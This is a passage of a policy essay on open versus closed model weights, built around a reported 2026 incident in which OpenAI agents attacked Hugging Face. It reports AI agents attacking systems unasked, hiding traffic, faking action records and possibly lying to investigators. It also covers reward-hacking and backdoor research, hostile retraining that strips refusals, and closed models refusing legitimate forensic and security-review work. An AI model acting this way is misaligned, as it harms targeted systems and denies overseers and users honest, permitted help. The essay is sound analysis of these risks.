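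Even so, the result seems to help the case against publication. The same weights behave far worse without the developer's set-up, which somebody who downloads them does not automatically get. EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a personal newsletter, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same result, arguing that if the system around a model makes this much difference, we can infer very little about safety from whether the weights are public.

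Operators of open models can add such a set-up themselves, and more easily than they can build a good sandbox. Part of what OpenAI tested is the Codex system prompt, which is ordinary text encouraging the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Anybody can write instructions like these, and a developer can publish them along with the weights. An ordinary operator has little reason to leave them out, since it gains nothing when its agent attacks a stranger's server. It is unclear whether other developers' models would obey such instructions as well as OpenAI's do.

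The reply is that nobody can make operators do any of this. Suppose that nine out of ten runs of a published model use a set-up that cuts the failure rate a hundredfold, and the tenth uses nothing. Total failures fall by 89%, and the unprotected runs account for 92% of those that remain. A developer that applied the same set-up to every run would have about one-eleventh as many failures. Making the set-up ten times better would barely reduce the published model's failures, because almost all of them come from operators who don't use it. For open weights, then, the share of operators who adopt the protections matters more than how good the protections are.

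The security specialist Bruce Schneier overstates this point in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). He writes that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cannot have guardrails because it is open. But he also writes that an agent's guardrails are in its harness. If so, one operator can give Kimi K3 as many guardrails as it likes, and the problem is that another can run it with none.

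The rejoinder also applies to closed developers. No one required OpenAI to use its production set-up in July, and it chose not to. To impose such a rule on closed models, a government would have to deal with only a handful of companies, whereas for a published model it would first have to find the operators.

### From failures to harm

More failures need not mean more harm. A thousand operators who each lose control of a few agents may do less damage than one company that loses control of thousands. Go back to the five developers and the thousand outside operators, and suppose that each developer runs 10,000 agents at a time and each outside operator runs ten. Suppose also that a failure involves all of an operator's agents, and that harm grows in proportion to their number. The expected number of agents out of control is then

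- for the developers, 5 × 1% × 10,000 = 500;
- for the outside operators, 1,000 × 0.1% × 10 = 10.

The outside operators are about thirteen times as likely to have at least one failure, but they cause one-fiftieth of the expected harm. The real difference in harm could be larger, because agents in large groups can help one another, as they did in July. Computing power is therefore as important as the number of operators. For now, anyone able to run thousands of copies of the largest open-weight models is probably a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

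An operator's access to other systems can matter just as much. One agent with an administrator's password for a hospital network could do more damage than hundreds confined to an empty test machine. EHO Musings offers a formula that came out of a chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In it, risk rises with an agent's reasoning ability, tools, authority, connectivity, persistence and scale, and falls with containment, monitoring and the enforcement of rules. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the formula is in effect a checklist, though a sensible one. A developer that publishes weights supplies the reasoning ability, and each operator decides most of the rest.

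A single rare disaster can also outweigh thousands of small failures. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models capable enough to raise the risk of pandemics, before adequate biodefences exist, would cause $100 billion to $1 trillion in expected damage a year. It values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which implies roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year. If that is roughly right, the number of agents that misbehave hardly matters to the decision to release such a model. But a break-in at a website for sharing AI models is not evidence about pandemics, so the pandemic argument needs separate support.

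Some people think that failures of open models will do little harm because stronger closed models will contain them. According to the February forum post, this was by far the most common answer its author heard when he asked people why they left open models out of their forecasts. He quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, who supposes that a small laboratory might publish the equivalent of an early-2027 frontier model in 2028. Kokotajlo thinks that many far more capable closed systems would by then probably find and stop any terrorist group that used it to make a weapon, though he says he isn't confident.

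The post's author replies that this would require worldwide surveillance within about two years, which few leaders in AI are willing to advocate. He adds that models are already starting to help with biological weapons, while the superintelligent defenders do not exist.

Alexander makes a more modest argument from the gap between closed and open models. He says that if companies learn to align their own models, a lead of about six months gives them time to warn everyone and prepare before open models reach the same level. He expects defenders to keep the advantage after that. The Center for AI Safety thinks attackers generally have the advantage. It gives the example of a vaccine, which takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to release, even with help from an advanced model.

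A closed model that is six months ahead helps only the defenders whom its developer allows to use it for defence. According to Foreign Policy, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the July attack, because both companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The escape proves that the chance of failure under a leading developer's control is not zero, but it does not measure the chance elsewhere. Less capable operators are not bound to fail just because OpenAI did, since most would not be trying to contain the same thing. OpenAI had weakened its models' refusals, set them to hacking, included tasks that may be impossible, and let some of them work far longer than its customers can. An operator who asks an agent to tidy up a spreadsheet may have a much worse sandbox and still face a smaller chance of an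 attack.

The July escape is most relevant to publication as evidence about the weights themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, joined in an attack that nobody had requested. If OpenAI had published Sol's weights, every operator would have received a model with that tendency. The evidence is weaker for other companies' open-weight models, but developers train those in broadly similar ways, with rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI suspects that such rewards encouraged its research model to probe the computers around it.

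The same evidence supports limits on closed development at least as well. OpenAI had published neither model, and it was running far more agents than most outsiders could. The Center for AI Safety concluded from the escapes that models will keep breaking out unless companies deliberately slow AI development, which applies first to closed laboratories. Supporters of openness can cite the same evidence. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes the July open letter in which technology companies defended open weights, warning that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

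Anyone who wants to restrict publication but leave closed development alone therefore has to explain why the two should be treated differently. The best explanation is that OpenAI was able to shut down its research model. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copies. The argument for restricting publication therefore depends mostly on the claim that no one can stop all the operators, and only a little on the claim that OpenAI failed.

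The argument also needs a premise about how publication changes the use of the model. Some runs of a published model would not otherwise have happened, and others would have happened on a closed model. If the failure rates per run are r(open) and r(closed), then

added failures = new runs × r(open) + moved runs × (r(open) − r(closed)).

Suppose that publication brings 100,000 new runs and moves another 900,000 from a closed model to the open one. Suppose also that the closed model fails once in a million runs and the open one once in 100,000. On average, the new runs add one failure and the moved runs add about eight. If open operators were as safe as the closed developer, the moved runs would add no failures and the new runs would add a tenth of one. If they were safer, publication could reduce the total.

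The conclusion therefore follows only if publication brings in enough new use, or moves enough use to operators with worse protections, to outweigh the effect of any operators who do better than the developer. The model must also be capable of serious failures, and no equally capable model can already be public, or the same operators would run that one. These premises are plausible for a frontier model released well ahead of its open rivals. OpenAI's hundredfold result suggests that the difference between r(open) and r(closed) could be large, but nobody has measured how many operators of open models use comparable protections.

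More failures raise expected harm only if some of the operators who fail have enough computing power, or access to important enough systems, to do real damage, and defenders are too slow to prevent it. These conditions are more likely to hold for a company that runs thousands of agents on its customers' data than for most people who download a model.

Alexander accepts much of this but still opposes pre-emptive restrictions on open weights. He expects the first disasters to be small, such as a wave of expensive hacks, and expects governments to ban open-weight models soon afterwards. Mowshowitz agrees that smaller disasters would probably come first, but doubts that anyone will react seriously until people get hurt, and he takes the muted response to the Hugging Face attack as a bad sign. Alexander's plan also has the problem that a ban passed after the first disaster could prevent the next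 release, but would leave the model that caused the disaster on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

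## The case that open weights make failures easier to find

On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and American leadership, but in two of its ten paragraphs the signatories argue that openness can make AI safer.

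The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model on release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models aren't safe by default either. Closed models can be breached, and they can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. If most of the economy depends on a few of them, each provider is a single point of failure. With open weights, the signatories argue, many teams can examine the same model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

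Incentives strengthen this argument, though the letter doesn't discuss them. A developer that finds a serious fault in its own closed model may have to delay a product or admit something embarrassing, and outsiders have little way of checking how hard it looked. Outside researchers can search a published model for faults without anyone's permission, and they have a reason to do so because they can publish what they find.

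The letter doesn't mention the Hugging Face attack or give an example of a fault that outsiders found in an open model. Individual supporters have been more specific. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues in a post quoted in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* that governments should regulate AI services and applications but not weights, just as they crash-test cars but don't regulate steel. He also argues that restricting weights would stop safety researchers from auditing models, which they can do only because the weights are public. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, believes openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, also accuses closed developers of stoking fear to win rules that hold back their rivals.

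Thomas Wolf, another co-founder of Hugging Face, considers unrestricted open-weight models vital for cyberdefence, according to The Stack's *We can't build a secure sandbox nor monitor our own model tests*. Willison (2026) worries in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the limits on closed models may make people less safe by making it harder for them to secure their own software.

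Wolf and Willison discuss using an open model to find faults in other things, such as a website's defences, while Delangue's point about audits concerns faults in the open model itself. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other, since a security team can use an open model to analyse somebody else's attack and learn nothing about the model's own faults.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent those chips out, and many smaller signatories build products that get cheaper when models do. Closed developers lose customers to open-weight models. The Next Web reports that cheap Chinese models are increasingly displacing American ones in US businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to list their shares. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Google and OpenAI did,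 so commercial interest doesn't reliably predict who signed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenAI as a later signer.

### Who detected the July attack

The July attack shows that outsiders can sometimes detect the failures of closed models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, but it had detected the intrusion only because the agents were on its servers. No outsider could see that agents had been misusing OpenAI's package store since May. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open-weight one, and it took OpenAI's records to settle that.

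OpenAI was also slower to explain itself. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares the 23-page account that the victim published on 27 July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its announcement the next day. OpenAI's full technical report followed four weeks later.

OpenAI did let independent investigators in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The investigators praised this as an excellent precedent, but it came with limits:

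- The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed some details of how it had trained the research model.
- The investigators could not query that model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

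The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied to them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked part of the record of their actions, though the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

Public weights would have removed one of these limits. Anyone with enough hardware could have rerun the research model and measured how readily it attacks outside systems, as Anthropic did with its own Mythos 5. But weights don't record what a model did on a particular company's network, so outsiders would still have needed OpenAI's logs to learn what 1,200 agents wrote to one another, or that staff had seen warnings in May and June.

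Another of Delangue's proposals would do more about this. He wants companies to disclose every cyberattack an AI agent carries out and the steps that led to it. Such a rule could apply to closed developers without anyone publishing weights. Its wording would matter, though, because the July attack began in a structured test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a report in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, points out that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report only certain grave events, and only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

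Outsiders can also find faults in closed models. The same report describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which all five frontier models tried to cheat on hacking tasks, at rates between 8% and 14%. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than its intended target about half the time. So an outside body didn't need published weights to measure much the same tendency that caused the July attack. But a government institute probably gets better access than a university laboratory would.

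### What GLM 5.2 did for Hugging Face

The best evidence from July in favour of open weights comes from the clean-up. Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 actions by the agents, and it first tried to analyse them with closed models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack code and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

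Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Staff used the model to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the logs never had to leave the company's systems.

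Hugging Face's longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), describes how the company used GLM 5.2. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents had disguised their traffic by splitting it into chunks, scrambling it with a key and compressing it. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after reproducing the key. GLM 5.2 helped undo the scrambling, decoded the hidden programs and built an interface for studying the agents' actions.

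But the disclosure doesn't show that GLM 5.2 discovered or stopped the attack. A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts raised the alarm, and Hugging Face doesn't say which models that system uses. According to noze, several of the company's defences produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them in time. The attack ended after the security team cut off network access.

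Some press accounts credited the model with a larger role. Shen (2026) wrote in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that it had helped contain the attack. Sherman (2026) wrote in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face used the model both to detect the breach and to respond to it. Delangue told CBS, "We defended ourselves with an open model". That is fair if defence includes working out afterwards which credentials to replace.

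The correction doesn't undermine Sherman's main argument. If the United States had banned Chinese open-weight models, Hugging Face would have lost access to the one it used for the investigation. He accepts that such models could contain backdoors and asks policymakers to weigh that risk against cases like this one.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint on to the providers. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Closed developers can also fix part of the problem without publishing their weights, by checking who a customer is and then relaxing the safeguards. OpenAI has a programme of this kind for cyberdefence and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. However, OpenAI still decides who counts as a defender, and the customer still has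 to send its logs to another company.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes similar refusals. Ng asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check the security of OpenWorker, his team's open-source agent. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model, so the team finished the review with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese open-weight models. Ng says this gave the team confidence in the software. His example shows that open models will do this work, but he doesn't report what flaws they found or missed, so it doesn't show how well they do it.

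### What researchers can do with the weights

Someone using a closed model through an API sends in text and gets text back. A researcher with the weights can also record the long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces while it works on a request. If these lists differ consistently between honest and deceptive answers, the researcher can calculate the difference, add it to or subtract it from the lists on new requests, and see whether the model becomes more or less deceptive. This gives better evidence about what causes the behaviour than prompting alone, because the researcher changes one thing inside the model and leaves the rest as it was.

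Published weights also make tests repeatable. The developer of a closed model can update it, change its hidden instructions or add a filter, so a result from March may not hold in June, and an outsider may not know why. A downloaded file stays the same, so a second team can run the first team's test on exactly the same model, without any filters a hosted service puts around it.

Retraining can reveal what a model's safety training hides. With public weights, outsiders can repeat tests like the one Thinking Machines ran on its Inkling models, instead of relying on the developer's word. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they decide which methods and data to allow.

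An experiment led by Anthropic researchers suggests that access to a model's weights and training data makes its failures easier to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers in its training would rate highly, even where it knew the scorers were wrong. They then asked four teams, which did not know this, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and most open-weight releases omit the training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for deep access in general than for publishing weights alone.

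### Flaws that researchers found in open models

Researchers have found faults in open-weight models this way. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Its researchers gave the model programming tasks and varied details that should have made no difference, such as who the code was for. Without such details, 19% of the model's answers contained security holes. When the request described an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

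CrowdStrike ran the published weights instead of using DeepSeek's service, so it could rule out a filter on that service as the cause. It suspected a side effect of training the model to follow the government's line, not deliberate sabotage. But DeepSeek had not published its training data, so outsiders could not check that explanation.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, also from 2025, Rager and colleagues looked for subjects that models refuse to discuss. They wrote the opening words of a model's answer or reasoning and let the model continue, which can make it list topics it would otherwise avoid. They tested this method on Tulu 3, a small model whose safety training data is public, and found 31 of its 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts.

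They then tested a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. The full model passed, but some of the refusals came back in a compressed copy. That fault would matter to many users, because people commonly compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Perplexity could easily have missed it by testing only the full model. But the method doesn't always require weights. The team also used it on Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku, which was possible because Anthropic's API let customers write the start of an answer.

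The discovery of another fault, emergent misalignment, is less favourable to the case for openness. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. GPT-4o is a closed model, and the researchers fine-tuned it through a service that OpenAI sells.

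Open weights became important when other researchers wanted to know why emergent misalignment happened. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced the fault in an open-weight Qwen model and found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the harmful answers. Subtracting that pattern greatly reduced such answers, even in versions the team had fine-tuned on different data. Outsiders could not have done this to GPT-4o, though OpenAI's own researchers studied its internal activity and reached similar conclusions.

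Together, these studies support a narrower claim than the letter's. Open weights help outsiders tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the service around it, study its causes, and check that a repair survives changes to the model. None of the studies uncovered anything like the July attack, in which agents spent days working together against a real company. The models they studied were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

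### How far the comparison with software goes

The signatories argue that open-source software has shown that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity". The best-known version of this idea is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The idea has limits even for software. The Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers, was in the widely used OpenSSL code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

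In 2024, somebody hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, and he found the backdoor by taking the software apart. Much of the backdoor was in files that programmers could not read as ordinary code, so people reviewing the source would probably have missed it.

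A published model is like a program released without its source code, and researchers have to study its weights in much the same way as they would study such a program. Experts do find faults in these programs, so outside scrutiny shouldn't be dismissed. But studying weights takes more skill and computing power than reading code, and far fewer people can do it.

More teams help only if they look in different places. Suppose each of 50 teams has a 5% chance of finding a certain fault. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If they all run the same test, the chance may be little more than 5%. Shared methods therefore weaken the argument that more teams will find more faults, just as shared flaws weaken the argument about many operators.

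Rare failures are harder to find. If an agent attacks an outside system once in 100,000 runs, a team needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. At a dollar a run, that would cost $300,000, and the team would have to know what to look for. The developer of a closed model can search its existing records, as Anthropic did after its own incidents, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records of what other people's copies did.

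A failure is much easier to study once someone has identified it, because researchers can build situations that provoke it. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in most runs of Anthropic's simulated incident. A few dozen runs are enough to measure a rate that high, so outside teams with the weights could investigate the behavior on a small budget. Open weights are therefore probably more useful for explaining a known failure than for discovering a rare one.

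### What private copies do

Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to examine but its use harder to observe. The best evidence about private use comes from a scan by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which maps computers connected to the internet. They searched for computers running Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

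Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. Fewer than that were running at any given time, since the scan detected 36% of them only once. About 23,000 persistent servers produced most of the activity. More than 48% of all the servers offered tool-calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, which broke the story in January 2026, described hundreds of such cases.

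Most of these servers weren't running anything close to a frontier model. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the largest open-weight models. The scan also recorded only how people had set up their servers, not what the models did on them, so it can't show whether any agents went wrong, or how many.

A later scan suggests that careless set-ups remain common. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which prompted for a login at the web address. The two scans looked for different things, so the lower total doesn't mean the problem has shrunk.

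SentinelLABS also found that nearly half of the servers used the same compression format. A fault in that format could affect all of them at once, but outside researchers could also download the same files and look for it. They could not, however, warn everyone who runs the files. For up to 19% of the servers, SentinelLABS could not establish what kind of network they were on. The scan could also detect only servers left open to the internet, so it missed copies behind a firewall, including those run by careful companies and criminals.

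An attack like the one in July would have been harder to explain if it had come from an open-weight model. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only because OpenAI got in touch. Someone running an open-weight model at home may keep no logs and has little reason to come forward.

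## The case for deciding model by model, by test

Nobody can observe what private copies of a model do, so the best time to examine it is before its weights are public. People who take the third position want the results of that examination to determine whether the developer may publish. They regard open weights as neither safe nor unsafe in themselves. A single rule for all open-weight models would be wrong for either a small model that sorts email or a model that can take over a company's network.

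### Mandatory tests and tiers of release

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment. He suspects that open weights are riskier, but he wants the tests to show whether they are and whether developers can reduce the risk.

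Amodei holds supporters of openness to the same standard. The signatories of the July open letter expect broad access to help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and says that testing before release should settle the question. That would be hard to do, because testers can measure how much a model helps someone who wants to make a virus, but whether defenders could keep up also depends on how fast the world can produce a vaccine.

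In his statement, Amodei doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or specify who would run the tests and what would happen to a model that failed. The last omission matters because the same result would have different consequences for closed and open-weight models. If a closed model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer can add filters, check who its customers are and still sell it. The developer of an open-weight model can only retrain it or keep the weights private. A rule that treats both kinds alike would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones, even if the testers had no preference.

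In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a more gradual approach, in which a developer may open a model only as far as credible evidence shows that people can manage the risks.

| Form of release | Who gets the weights | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Most models |
| Verified download | Researchers whose credentials the developer has checked | Frontier models above a danger threshold that have clear scientific value |
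| Hosted access | Nobody outside; researchers use the model on controlled machines | Academic work on models too risky to hand over |
| None | Nobody | Models that no available safeguard makes safe enough |

The verified download follows the approach of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive records only to approved researchers who meet security standards. It is the weakest of the restricted options because one careless or dishonest researcher could make the model public by putting the file online. Hosted access avoids this risk but rules out some of the experiments on a model's internals that make open weights useful to researchers.

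Özcan and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to government AI institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. They also accept that capabilities may eventually make every form of openness unsafe, which would leave most of the world without access to the strongest models.

Their main argument for common standards is that developers now reach opposite decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and added extra protections. Shortly afterwards, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. DeepSeek may have been right about R1, because general benchmarks are a poor measure of danger, but without a common test outsiders had no good way to know.

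### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss shows what such a test involves. The model is now far behind the frontier, but the method still applies.

Developers of earlier open-weight models typically estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. In their tests, gpt-oss scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After they altered the model, it beat their baseline for human experts.

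OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a model like it from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss as that attacker would, using OpenAI's own methods for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable.

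For the biology version, the researchers also trained the model to search the web and gave it biology questions from public and private collections. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it trailed the experts most at that task. For the cybersecurity version, the model practised on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line, hacking tools and a browser. It had to find a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym, the test behind the July escape.

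OpenAI compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download. It also compared both altered versions with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, or poses a comparable danger in another field. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below High too.

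In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1 with a browser. OpenAI had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's training data, but this made no clear difference to its scores.

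In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and neither model could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's mistakes had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching source code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm first.

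Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little risk, and OpenAI considered their results when deciding to publish. They warned that open-weight models could still become dangerous through a series of small increases in capability, so developers should also consider how capable a model is in absolute terms.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that in this study OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a moving target, under its own framework and without outside oversight. SecureBio's tests gave outsiders some part in the process, but OpenAI alone made the decision. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

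The study has a bigger gap on straying agents, because it measured what gpt-oss could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, not how often the model would attack an outside system unasked. Hostile retraining is the wrong way to find that out, because most operators don't want to make their agents more dangerous. A test for the July failure would give the model, as released, long or impossible tasks in the bare set-up a careless operator might use, and count how often it attacked something outside the task. Amodei's proposal would allow such a test because it includes alignment, but a developer that copied the gpt-oss study would not run one.

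### What developers of 2026 models have shown

Before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, Thinking Machines tested versions that comply with harmful requests. The most informative tests of the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi models came from governments.

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, released the results of a joint evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute. One part used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM 5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious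 outcome, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

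Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, since one success is consistent with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. The per-attempt rate also understates what a persistent attacker could do. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

The testers evaluated K3 as Moonshot served it, without extra training in hacking, so this was not a worst-case test like OpenAI's. CAISI says Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests they could run. The testers did not need to remove K3's refusals, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot then published the weights, along with a technical report and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

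Moonshot paid more attention to hacking with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November.

The UK institute published its own results on 8 December, after the weights were out. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*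 (Martin, 2026).

Moonshot may have reduced the model's hacking ability, but outsiders could not test the unreleased version for comparison. The released model was still as good at hacking as a leading closed model from a few months earlier. This is a good reason to want measurements as well as a developer's assurance.

Moonshot offers a model for about eleven days before publishing its weights, which gives outsiders a chance to test it. The institutes published their K3 results with four days to spare, but the UK's results for K3.1 Pro came about five weeks after Moonshot's deadline for the weights. Outsiders who can use a model only through Moonshot's service also can't retrain it as an attacker would. If Moonshot waited longer and let outsiders retrain the model, they could run a proper worst-case test, and governments wouldn't have to trust the developer's own results.

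When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo on 1 December, it led with benchmarks for programming and office work. Ergo scored 65% on programming tasks that Amazon had kept out of the training data, beating every other open-weight model Amazon tested and GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI's previous generation. Such scores help customers choose a model, and they roughly indicate hacking risk because programming and hacking skills overlap, but they can't replace a test of what Ergo does after hostile retraining.

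Özcan and colleagues found that as of July 2025 Mistral, the French developer of the open-weight Mistral Large 4, had published a framework for moderating what users type but no tests of dangerous capabilities. They made a similar complaint about Meta, which had a safety framework but had published no assessment of its Llama 4 models against it.

### What a test can miss

Testing offers less protection when a release can't be reversed. If testers underestimate the risk of a closed model, its developer can restrict it once the mistake becomes clear, but a developer can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model should therefore have to pass by a wider margin than a closed one.

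It is hard to say how wide, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, and they note that software that tracks an agent's progress and divides the work among several agents could have raised gpt-oss's scores. Restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data could also have raised them.

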